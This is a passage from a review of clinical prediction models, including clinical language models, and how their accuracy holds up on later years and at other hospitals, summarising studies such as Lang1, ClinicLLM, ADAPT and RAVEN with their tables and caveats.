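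The paper does not name the hospitals, but the patient and note counts for its first two match those of Tisch and Brooklyn. On the later notes, ClinicLLM scored 0.746 at Hospital 1, 0.730 at Hospital 2, 0.699 at Hospital 3 and 0.512 at Hospital 4, which is close to guessing. Hospitals 3 and 4 had supplied only 4,502 and 3,451 of the 161,773 training notes.

Too little data probably explains part of the gaps between hospitals, but Hospital 1 still had better results when Rahman and colleagues trained on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2. Unfamiliar wording does not explain the gaps, since perplexity on the later notes was almost the same at all four hospitals.

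Performance varied more with age and illness than with language. The AUROC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60, although half of the training notes came from the older group. It fell from 0.748 for patients with few other illnesses to 0.581 for those with the most. It was 0.652 for patients with government insurance, many of them elderly, and 0.764 for those with private insurance. The difference between Black and white patients was about 0.01.

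Patients within one age group are more alike and therefore harder to rank, so not all of these gaps mean that the model handles older patients' notes badly. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a hospital whose patients are mostly old.

The team compared three ways of adapting the model. Local fine-tuning used only the hospital's own notes. Matched fine-tuning, which they tried at the two small hospitals, used notes from anywhere in the system that resembled the hospital's own. Clustered fine-tuning sorted all the notes into four groups by similarity and trained a separate model on each. The table gives the AUROC on the later notes.

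| Hospital | Trained on all four | Local | Matched | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.740 | not tried | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.732 | not tried | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Local fine-tuning did best overall. The paper's headline gain of 0.25% to 11.74% is a relative change and omits Hospital 1, where performance fell slightly. AUROC rose by 0.2 points at Hospital 2, 1.7 at Hospital 3 and 6.0 at Hospital 4.

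The gain at Hospital 4 is less certain than it looks. If that hospital supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. The improvement in calibration is more convincing. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3 and from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4. Only 14% of patients at Hospital 4 were readmitted, so a gap of 0.42 means the shared model greatly overestimated their risk. Simple recalibration might have removed much of that error without fine-tuning, but the team did not report trying it.

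A team that tested only on a random split would have adopted matched fine-tuning. On that split, it raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.751 at Hospital 3 and from 0.709 to 0.748 at Hospital 4, but on later notes it lowered the AUROC at both hospitals. The shared model's poor performance at Hospital 4 was partly due to time, since it scored 0.709 there on notes from the training years and 0.512 on notes from a few months later.

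### Lang1 and a test in 2024

The temporal test sets for NYUTron and ClinicLLM begin within weeks of the last training label. A 2025 paper by Jiang, Chen and colleagues extends that gap to more than two and a half years. It introduces Lang1, a family of generative models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, pretrained on web text and 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes from 2003 to 2023. To get a prediction, the team adds the task after the note as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model gives each answer.

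They also built a benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. Its five tasks are to predict readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and refusal of an insurance claim, and to estimate a standard score for chronic illness. Each task has three test periods. For readmission, these are a random sample of notes up to May 2021, the notes from June to December 2021, and 97,586 notes from 2024. All the labels for fine-tuning come from the first period.

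Both NYUTron and the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 scored lower on readmission prediction in each later period. Lang1's AUROC in 2024 was 0.765. Overlap with the training data does not seem to have inflated this score, since removing the 2024 patients who had also appeared in training raised it slightly, to 0.770. Those patients were on average 13 years older than the others, which may have made them harder to rank.

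Jiang and colleagues conclude that larger models pretrained on more recent clinical text are more robust over time. They compared versions that differed only in size or pretraining text. When both were pretrained on the old NYUTron notes, the 1-billion-parameter model did better in 2024 than the 100-million-parameter one. Switching to the newer collection of notes improved the larger model further but did not help the smaller one.

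The newer collection's benefit could come from volume or variety rather than recency. It contains 14.5 times as many words as the old one, adds pathology and radiology reports, and extends back to 2003 as well as forward to 2023. The comparison also covers only 2024, so the larger model's higher score is useful to a hospital but does not show that the model loses accuracy more slowly.

Increasing model size brought little improvement. In a revised version of the paper with the same title, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a mean AUROC of 0.852 over the five tasks for the 1-billion-parameter model and only marginal gains from the 7-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion-parameter model's mean was only slightly above that of NYUTron, which is about a tenth of its size. Lang1's practical advantage is that a single version fine-tuned on all five tasks together came within one point of five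 versions, each fine-tuned on one task.

### Lang1 in Boston

Unlike NYUTron, Lang1 also had external validation. The team fine-tuned it on New York labels alone and tested it on MIMIC-III, then compared it with a version fine-tuned on Boston labels. They did the same with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of similar size from Meta.

| Model and source of labels | Readmission | Death in hospital | Length of stay |
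|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1, New York | 0.664 | 0.837 | 0.652 |
| Lang1, Boston | 0.677 | 0.855 | 0.648 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, New York | 0.608 | 0.831 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Boston | 0.583 | 0.773 | 0.552 |

For Lang1, New York labels worked almost as well as Boston labels, and the differences were about the size of the margins of error. Llama did better with New York labels, apparently because there were more of them. This advantage disappeared when the team cut the New York readmission set to the size of the Boston one.

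The scores are still 10 to 12 points lower than on the same tasks in New York, and tuning on Boston labels recovered almost none of the difference. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the Boston data rather than the move between hospitals. MIMIC-III covers intensive care patients, who are more alike than a whole hospital's patients, its notes have had identifiers removed, and its records end in 2012. On one task the score fell from 0.765 in New York to 0.664 in Boston, but a model tuned in Boston reached only 0.677. Without that comparison, a developer might blame the New York training for the fall, so studies at other hospitals also need a locally trained model.

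### General-purpose models

The Lang1 papers also argue that hospitals should train their own small models instead of prompting large general ones. On ReMedE, DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, scored between 0.604 and 0.711 on four tasks, but 0.942 on predicting death in hospital, where Lang1 scored 0.959. The team suggests that signs of approaching death are common in published medical writing, whereas readmissions and insurance refusals depend on factors seldom described online. GPT-4o averaged 0.595, but the team could not access its probabilities and estimated them by asking each question ten times, which gives coarse risk estimates.

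Both models date from January 2025 or earlier and were still the leading general models in the March 2026 revision, so ReMedE provides no evidence about the strongest general models of late 2026. Newer studies on other data mostly find the same split between tasks. *MedJev* (2026) tested a medical model without fine-tuning it for each task, and the model scored 0.926 for predicting death in hospital. For readmission, it and the models trained on that task all scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so fine-tuning helped little there, although trained models did better on several other operational outcomes. In *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026), small models from Google's Gemma 4 family scored at most 0.56 on readmission without examples and 0.61 with four.

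*ReMedi* (2026) reports near-random results from prompting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to reason step by step, predicted a return for 99% of the patients who came back and for 97% of those who did not. Its yes-or-no answers are therefore useless, but it may still rank patients sensibly if asked for a risk. *ClinicRealm*, by contrast, describes modern language models as robust at prediction from notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, though MIMIC text may have been in a general model's training data. ReMedE is a cleaner test because its notes have never left NYU Langone. The ReMedE team plans to let outside researchers submit models for scoring without seeing the records.

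## Retrospective tests on later years

NYUTron's temporal split compared one training period with the seven months that followed. Researchers can't tell from a single later period whether accuracy slips a little each year, drops at a particular date or was only briefly low. With a long run of dated records, they can find out by training the same kind of model several times with successively later cutoffs and testing every version on every year.

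### Reading the matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) define the design in *Drift Happens*. They divide the timeline into periods, train a model on everything up to period *i*, test it on period *j*, and enter the score as M(i, j) in a matrix. If the model has already trained on period *j*, they test it only on records held back from training. The invented numbers below show how to read the matrix.

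| Trained on records up to | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 2020 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2022 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the top row, the AUROC of the 2018 model falls by six points in four years, to 0.74. In the last column, a model trained on data up to 2022 scores only 0.76 on the same 2022 patients. The age of the 2018 model therefore accounts for two of the six points. Retraining would not recover the other four, because the 2022 patients were harder for any model to rank.

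Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, turn the column comparison into a formula. The ageing effect for a model Δ years old is

A(Δ) = average over test years t of (AUROC of a model from year t − AUROC of a model from year t − Δ) / (AUROC of a model from year t − 0.5)

The denominator is the part of the score above chance. In the invented example, a four-year-old model has lost 0.02 of 0.26, or 7.7%. Part of this loss may still be due to the amount of training data, because a model with a later cutoff usually trains on more records. Some teams avoid this by training each model on a single year of records, but this makes every model weaker.

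Testing a model on later years from the same hospital isolates the effect of time fairly well, because the task and method also stay the same. Nobody acts on the predictions, so no warning can prevent an outcome and make the model look wrong. But the test therefore misses how a model in use can change the care it is predicting, which is its main limitation. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers can also redefine them, which a hospital cannot do when predicting for future patients.

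A matrix also contains less independent evidence than one might expect from its size. Ten years of data give 45 pairs in which the training year precedes the test year, but all 45 come from the same period, with one pandemic and one change of diagnosis codes.

Public data allow only rough tests on later years. *MIMIC-IV* gives three-year windows instead of dates, so *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) trains on the earliest window and tests on that window and the fourth, leaving out the fifth because it has too few notes. The benchmark in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) draws 250 admissions from each of four periods and scores each model on every period. With 250 cases, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, so gradual decline would be hard to see.

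### Pretraining on coded records at Stanford

The best-known clinical study of this kind is *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023). It uses CLMBR ("clinical language model-based representations"), an EHR foundation model pretrained to predict the codes that a patient's record will gain the next day. The team froze the pretrained model and trained a logistic regression on its output for each of four tasks: predicting death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, admission to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days.

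The comparison model was a logistic regression whose inputs were the codes that had appeared in the patient's record and how recently they had appeared. The team trained both kinds of model on patients admitted from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on new patients from those years, from 2013–2016 and from 2017–2021. The table gives the fall in AUROC relative to 2009–2012.

| Task and later period | Pretrained model | Code-based regression |
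|---|---|---|
| Long stay, average of both periods | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Intensive care admission, 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission, 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The paper's main result is an average fall of 3% after five to nine years with pretraining and 7% without. These averages cover tasks on which the regression clearly deteriorated, mainly long stays and intensive care admission. On readmission, the main task in the NYU studies, the pretrained model started with no better a score than the regression and lost more accuracy. Calibration results were mixed, so a hospital that acts on the predicted risk itself can't assume that pretraining will keep that risk accurate, even where it preserves the ranking of patients.

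Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the pretraining set, from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. With more patients, the larger of their two network designs ranked patients better, both in the early years and in 2020–2021. But the smallest set covered 2009 to 2012, while the largest ran to 2019, one year before the later test period. They acknowledge that this closeness in time may explain some of the gain. Lang1's collection of notes is also both newer and larger, so neither study shows that more old data would help a model perform well for longer.

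### Training for years that have not happened

Guo and colleagues wrote that earlier attempts to train models that resist changes over time had "little to no success". *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes the usual alternative as monitoring a model and updating it when it deteriorates. Xiong and colleagues try again to build in resistance beforehand, with a method called ADAPT. They test it on suicide risk among patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Their regression model uses no language model. It predicts a recorded suicide attempt in the year after a visit from 103 features built from codes, plus age, gender and race.

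ADAPT fits a separate regression to each past year and to the current one. It then forms weighted mixtures of these regressions and keeps those that still predict reasonably well on held-out current patients. Each remaining mixture represents a possible future in which some old patterns return and some new ones persist. Finally, ADAPT chooses the model with the smallest worst-case error across these futures. The only data it needs from earlier years are the regression coefficients, so a hospital does not have to keep or share the old patient records.

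The table compares ADAPT with three other ways of using past years. Pooling fits one regression to all the records so far. TransGLM pulls the current year's regression towards those of similar years. Maximin, like ADAPT, guards against the worst case, but it does not check the mixtures against current patients.

| Method | AUROC, same-year test | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
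| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| Pooling | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.46% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

The losses are percentages of the part of the AUROC above 0.5, so a 7.65% loss for a model that starts at 0.815 is a drop of about 0.024. Maximin declined most slowly over eight years because its initial score was lower, and an eight-year-old ADAPT model would still rank patients better than a new Maximin model. A hospital choosing a model should therefore give more weight to the expected score in the last year of use than to the rate of decline.

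The team also tested the Boston models at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. They compared older and newer Boston models on the same Duke patients, which separates the effect of a model's age from the effect of moving it to another health system. ADAPT lost 2.64% after two years, almost the same as in Boston, while TransGLM lost 24.8% after eight years.

The Boston results also show why the column comparison matters. ADAPT models built for years as early as 2010 all scored at least 0.862 on patients from 2020, above ADAPT's average of 0.815 when the training and test years matched. A team that followed one old model forward could have concluded that it had improved over time, when in fact the 2020 patients were easier to rank.

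ADAPT's main assumption is that the future will resemble some mixture of the past, and the paper notes that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures. The evaluation kept every patient who attempted suicide but only 20 others for each of them. This sampling doesn't affect the AUROC, but it means the evaluation doesn't measure whether the predicted risks match the real frequency of attempts.

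### Evidence from outside medicine

Two recent studies address the same questions about neural networks and language models on a larger scale, but neither uses patient records. Holzinger and Colletti tested many network designs on American school yearbook portraits, Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. They measured decay as the average score on test data from the same period as the training data, minus the average score on data from later periods.

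On the portraits, where the task was to tell male from female pupils, the best convolutional networks (which build up an image from small local patterns) fell about 14 points, from about 93% accuracy within their own period to an average of 79% on later years. A plain network fell seven points, from 69% to 62%, so the steadiest model was again far from the most accurate. Large pretrained networks, frozen and given only a new final layer, lost between eight and ten points. The paper concludes that the details that best separate the classes in one era, such as hairstyles, are often the first to change. On the scientific abstracts, most designs lost about three points.

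The same could happen with the phrasing of clinical notes, but the text part of the study gives limited support for this extrapolation, because the designs differed clearly on product reviews but hardly differed on the abstracts.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate language models of 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year. They measured how much worse each model predicted text from another year than a model trained on that year. The gap was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when models predicted text from later years than from equally distant earlier years.

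If clinical text behaves in the same way, old records are an easier test for a new general model than future ones. A 2026 model's good score on MIMIC-III would then overstate how well it will handle notes written in 2028.

Thomas and colleagues also scored 19 open models on 12 dated sets of questions and tasks. Four of the sets come from biomedical literature and none from hospital records. The latest year's score predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. This is a reason to be wary of a single score for a dataset that pools admissions from 2008 to 2022. On newer examples, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news.

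### What makes the fall large or small

In the clinical studies, the size of the fall in performance depends heavily on the task and the model's inputs. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a single year of admissions to 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong, from 2008 to 2017, and tested it on patients from 2018. The models combine decision trees and use measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care, with no text. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with training data from 2008, 0.881 with data from 2013 and 0.878 with data from 2017.

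A model nine years older therefore lost less than three points. The most influential inputs were age, level of consciousness and urine output, and their relation to the risk of death probably changes slowly. This fits the argument that relations based on physiology last longer than those based on hospital practice. However, Zhao and colleagues do not report calibration for each year, and APACHE IV, the standard equation that Hong Kong uses, overestimated deaths over the same period despite an AUROC of 0.875.

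How researchers define the outcome can also hide or create a fall in performance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data Mining in Liver Disease*, classified patients at a Beijing hospital as having autoimmune liver disease, liver injury caused by drugs, or chronic hepatitis B. Three language models converted laboratory results and free-text reports of scans and other examinations into lists of numbers, which a conventional classifier used together with the laboratory values. The table gives the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three diseases.

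| Test | Laboratory values only | With language-model features |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 2010–2025 | 0.791 | 0.835–0.837 |
| Trained on 2010–2019, tested on 2020–2025 | 0.799 | 0.852–0.858 |

Neither approach lost accuracy on the later patients, and the language-model features kept their advantage. Both results held when the team split autoimmune disease into its two main types.

This is the most favourable result for text in any of these studies, but the team had removed much of what usually changes over time. A senior hepatologist reviewed every old case against current diagnostic criteria, and the team dropped those that no longer qualified. They also excluded patients with cancer, diabetes or more than one liver disease. Of 162,159 patients screened, 7,543 remained. The language models were also newer than most of the test records, so only the classifier built on their output was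 trained strictly on earlier data.

Hospital labels are seldom this consistent. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for finding dataset shift, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) simulated 96,000 pregnancies with inconsistent labels. In the first two years, coding errors gave some women without gestational diabetes the diagnosis. Models trained on those years did badly once the coding improved, although the women's simulated biology had not changed.

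A change in the outcome rate alone (pure label shift) leaves the AUROC unchanged, so if the AUROC also falls sharply, something else must have changed too. Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, studied infections with *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that often resists treatment, at a hospital in Romania. Their model uses a table of patient details and laboratory results to predict whether an infection resists every antibiotic tested. Its AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 and 0.586 on 2024. Between the two periods, the share of resistant infections fell from 75.7% to 37.6%.

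The paper gives the size of the 2024 test set as 60 in some places and 93 in others. The yearly counts and resistance rates fit 93, of which 35 were resistant. The 95% interval for the later score runs from 0.468 to 0.695, so the true value could be anywhere from chance level to modest skill. The team had only 177 earlier infections for 65 inputs, and a correction for overfitting had already lowered the earlier score to 0.874.

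The inputs also include the results of the antibiotic tests that define the outcome. A rule that simply checked those results would have worked just as well in later years, which suggests that the model had picked up incidental patterns among a few patients. Adding the first fifth of the 2024 cases to the training data left the score at 0.584. This model's performance did collapse, but that is poor evidence of how fast clinical models in general get worse over time.

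An abrupt event can reduce a model's accuracy more than several years of gradual change. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, models based on diagnosis codes lost a little accuracy each year and then much more from October 2015, when the codes switched to their tenth edition. The suicide study covers the same switch. On patients from 2020, pooled regression scored 0.888 with data up to 2019 but only 0.824 with data up to 2015. ADAPT scored 0.869 when built for 2016 and 0.863 when built for 2015, so the switch barely affected it.

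Fernández-Narro and colleagues came closest to testing a full matrix of training years against test years on clinical free text, using 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain from 2014 to 2025. A language model converted the dispatcher's notes on each call into numbers, and a conventional classifier used them to predict whether the patient's life was in immediate danger. The text changed sharply at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and record system. Models trained only on the earliest calls did worst on later years, while models trained on all the years together performed steadily on recent calls.

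The pandemic had the opposite effect there. Every model scored best on calls from 2020, whichever years it had trained on. The paper attributes this to the lockdown, which reduced the number and variety of injuries and routine emergencies and left calls that were easier to classify. A test that used 2020 as its only later year would have shown an improvement over time, but the score would have fallen again once ordinary emergencies returned.

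## Retrospective tests at other hospitals

A test on later years keeps the hospital the same, but a test at another hospital changes the patients, staff, record software and local vocabulary all at once, and often the years as well. Researchers can't separate the effects of all these changes, but they can control how much the model learns from the new hospital before they score it.

### Three meanings of "generalises"

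Some researchers test the model unchanged on the new hospital's patients. If the score holds up, the relations the model learned at the old hospital also apply at the new one, which is what most readers take "generalises" to mean. Others first fine-tune the model on a small set of local cases. A good score then means that the old hospital's data reduced the number of local cases needed, though the model might have been useless without that fine-tuning. The usual benchmark is a model trained from scratch on local data alone. If that model does well, only the method has generalised, because the model was not trained on any other hospital's patients.

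Together, the scores can show why a model does worse somewhere else. Let H be the score at the home hospital, U the unchanged model's score at the new hospital, and L the score of a model trained there. Then

H − U = (H − L) + (L − U)

H − L measures how much harder the task is at the new hospital, and L − U measures the performance lost by using a model from another hospital. By these measures, nearly all of Lang1's fall between New York and Boston came from the harder task. The split is reliable only if the local model is good. If the new hospital has too few cases to train a good one, L comes out too low, and the loss from moving the model looks smaller than it is.

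### Self-harm notes at three Australian hospitals

Emergency nurses write a line or two about each patient on arrival. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) uses these notes to count cases of self-harm, which diagnosis codes often miss. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b first reads every note and discards about 94% of them as unrelated to self-harm. For the rest, it writes out the evidence, including what the patient did, how and with what intent. A logistic regression then combines the original note with part of this written evidence to estimate the probability of self-harm. Only the regression was trained on labelled notes, all from the Royal Melbourne Hospital between 2012 and 2017.

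The team tested the system unchanged at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a largely rural area, and at Sunshine Hospital in Melbourne's western suburbs. The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Random guessing would get an AUPRC about equal to the frequency of the outcome, which here is between 1% and 2%.

| Test notes | Self-harm rate | AUPRC | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
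|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Melbourne, 2012–2017 | 1.37% | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.840 | 0.815 |
| Royal Melbourne, 2018–2022 | 1.52% | 0.881 | 0.981 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Latrobe, 2012–2017 | 1.68% | 0.884 | 0.990 | 0.813 | 0.838 |
| Latrobe, 2018–2022 | 1.63% | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.801 | 0.836 |
| Sunshine, 2019–2022 | 1.06% | 0.816 | 0.985 | 0.710 | 0.846 |

The model performed almost as well at Latrobe as at Royal Melbourne, although nurses at Latrobe write notes about twice as long. At Sunshine its AUPRC fell to 0.816. A regression trained on Sunshine's own notes reached only 0.824, so nearly all of the fall came from the task being harder there. The local regression had 644 cases of self-harm to learn from, compared with 1,082 at Royal Melbourne, which may have lowered its score slightly.

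Self-harm was less frequent at Sunshine than at Royal Melbourne, which would have cut the system's precision from 0.84 to 0.80 even if its recall and false alarm rate had stayed the same. But the system also wrongly flagged a larger share of patients without self-harm, about 0.37% instead of 0.22%, and its precision fell to 0.71. The locally trained regression had a precision of 0.805 and a recall of 0.771. The two regressions ranked patients about equally well, so Sunshine could probably get a similar balance of precision and recall by raising the threshold of the Royal Melbourne one.

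Wrong labels may be another part of the explanation. Chen read 60 false alarms from each hospital, and some of those from Sunshine described overdoses with a stated wish to die, though the human annotators had marked them as negative. Wrong labels lower any model's score, wherever it was trained, so they would also help to explain why local training made so little difference.

The team also fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on the raw notes from Royal Melbourne. It scored 0.880 on the first test there, almost level with the three-stage system, but 0.856 at Latrobe and 0.737 at Sunshine. Tests at Royal Melbourne alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer either design. Chen and colleagues suggest that the written evidence depends less on local wording than the notes do, because one model writes all of it from the same prompt. This is plausible, but all three hospitals are public and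 in the same Australian state, and the performance of a system like this may drop further in another country.

### When the author matters more than the hospital

Two notes from the same hospital can differ more than two notes from different hospitals. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fine-tuned encoder models on 700 clinic notes by epilepsy specialists. The models classified whether the patient was seizure-free and extracted the phrases giving seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. Their agreement with human readers on seizure freedom fell by 0.17 on notes by the university's other neurologists, and by a further 0.12 on notes by doctors outside neurology.

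The team then ran the same models on 100 notes written by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Agreement on whether patients were seizure-free fell by 0.12, a smaller drop than between specialties in Pennsylvania. Agreement on extracted phrases hardly changed, at 0.89 for seizure frequency and 0.87 for the last seizure, compared with 0.90 and 0.88 in Pennsylvania.

To find out why some notes were harder, the team measured how closely each Pennsylvania test note resembled the training notes in wording and meaning, separately for the sentence containing the answer and the text around it. The models did better on notes that resembled the training notes. Similarity in the surrounding text mattered more for judging seizure freedom, while similarity in the answer sentence mattered more for finding phrases. When a cardiologist mentions epilepsy in one line of a long note about the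 heart, the surrounding text is unfamiliar to the model even if that line is clear. Also, 35% of notes from outside neurology contained no clear answer about seizures, compared with 8% of specialists' notes.

The Michigan notes could not leave Michigan, so this analysis does not cover them, and the reason for the fall there is uncertain. One possible cause is the software that extracts the relevant passage for the model. Michigan's notes lacked Pennsylvania's section headings, so the team rewrote this software, and the new version captured all of the right information in only 85% of notes. The Michigan scores also depend on one reviewer, who could see the models' answers while judging them, and this may have made agreement look higher than it was.

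### American models on Pakistani notes

Performance can drop far more when a model moves between continents. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) used 200 notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network, in which six clinicians marked the medical concepts. They fine-tuned four medical encoders on either American benchmark notes or 120 of the Pakistani notes, then tested them on both kinds. They also tested ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning. The table gives the F1 scores for finding problems, tests and treatments.

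| Model | Tuned and tested on US notes | Tuned on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Tuned and tested in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron (base) | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 |

BioMegatron lost 0.155 when it moved from American to Pakistani notes, and training on 120 local notes recovered 0.122 of that, so the Pakistani notes were not much harder once a model had seen some. This split between recovered and remaining loss is the reverse of Sunshine's. BioMegatron also did poorly in the other direction, scoring only 0.578 on American notes after being tuned in Pakistan.

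Lower scores at another hospital may come from differences in annotation as well as the more obvious differences in English, drug names and note formats. If one team marks "severe chest pain" as the problem and another marks only "chest pain", a model trained on the first team's labels loses points when tested on the second's. Fine-tuning teaches the model both the local language and the local marking rules, so an improved F1 score doesn't show how much each contributed.

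ChatGPT behaved differently from the encoders, scoring 0.767 on the American notes and 0.910 on the Pakistani ones, where it beat every model the team had tuned. The team attributes this to ChatGPT's broader training data and its practice at following instructions, but calls both explanations speculative. The result is also uncertain because the test used only 60 notes from one hospital network. Still, the version tested, GPT-3.5, is several generations old, so a hospital in a similar position should now try a current general model before paying clinicians to label notes for fine-tuning.

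### How much local data coded-event models need

The best evidence on data quantity comes from EHR foundation models. Guo and colleagues took a model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, tested it at a children's hospital in Toronto and on the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV, and compared it with decision-tree models trained from scratch at each site. The scores are AUROCs averaged over eight prediction tasks, covering death, long stay, readmission and five dangerous laboratory results.

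| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, all local labelled data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, frozen, with a local final layer | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, further pretrained on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

All of these tests used a model adapted to local patients, since even the frozen version needed a final layer fitted to them. The frozen version's advantage over the decision trees was within the margin of error. The version with further pretraining was clearly better, and it needed only 128 labelled examples per task, half of them with the outcome, to match decision trees trained on all the labelled examples.

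That figure leaves out most of the data the hospital must supply. Further pretraining needs no labels, but matching a model pretrained locally from scratch took 10% of the training records in Toronto and 40% in Boston, or roughly 100,000 patients at each. The 64 examples with the outcome can take a long time to collect. Only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died in hospital, so finding 64 deaths takes about 11,000 admissions. The team also used the full validation sets to choose settings, assuming that a hospital would have them.

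The decision trees clearly beat the further-pretrained Stanford model on one task included in the average, predicting a stay of at least seven days. They scored 0.866 to its 0.839 in Toronto and were slightly ahead in Boston. Length of stay probably depends more on local discharge habits than a dangerously low platelet count does.

Differences between tasks are sharper in *Foundation models for electronic health records* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-IV stays from 2008 to 2019. They then tested it at the University of Chicago's hospital on patients from May 2020 onwards, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning on the first 5% of Chicago patients. The scores are AUROCs for predictions made 24 hours after admission.

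| Test | Death in hospital | Stay of 7 days or more | Intensive care admission | Mechanical ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.867 |
| Chicago, unchanged | 0.914 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Chicago, after local fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death were as accurate at the second hospital as at the first, but predictions of intensive care and ventilation lost most of their accuracy. Whether a patient goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds and triage rules, and the pandemic changed both. But Boston's records end before the pandemic and Chicago's begin with it, so the test can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of the period.

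Local fine-tuning rescued the two failing predictions but made the other two slightly worse, probably because the local sample was small and unusual. It had about 7,000 stays and 150 deaths, all among patients first admitted in the five weeks from 1 March 2020. The model had already learned to predict death from a far larger group of patients, and what it learned worked in Chicago. Fine-tuning on the local sample made those predictions worse. A hospital should therefore test whether fine-tuning helps each task, using patients kept out of the tuning. Burkhart and colleagues did not train a model from scratch in Chicago, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap more local data could close.

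### Transfer without local examples

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) ran the stricter test in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. Their model, RAVEN, learned from the coded records of about 1.29 million NYU Langone patients to predict everything that will be recorded at a patient's next visit. The team calculates the risk of a disease as the probability that its codes will appear by a given date, so there is no final layer to fit. They applied RAVEN to Stanford patients leaving hospital to predict first diagnoses of six diseases within a year.

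Stanford records many things under codes that were not in RAVEN's training data, and the team could use only 25% of the data rows. Even so, RAVEN predicted lupus and hypertension better than four kinds of model trained on up to 128 Stanford examples with the disease and 128 without. When trained on all the Stanford data, the best of these models beat RAVEN on all six diseases, although RAVEN still beat at least one of them on five. The best model's lead was small for hypertension (0.718 against 0.705) and large for pancreatic cancer (0.885 against 0.786).

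These scores somewhat overstate RAVEN's performance. The team tested three versions and compared the best one for each disease, but a hospital without local labels could not know in advance which version that would be. For coeliac disease the best version scored 0.672, while the version that Gao and colleagues chose for their main results scored 0.572. The test also included only 21 patients who developed coeliac disease and 20 who developed lupus. RAVEN's raw risk scores were poorly calibrated even at NYU Langone. Recalibration there cut the average calibration error by about 90%, but it requires patients with known outcomes. A hospital could use an unchanged model to rank patients, but it would need local outcome data before telling a patient the risk is 10%.

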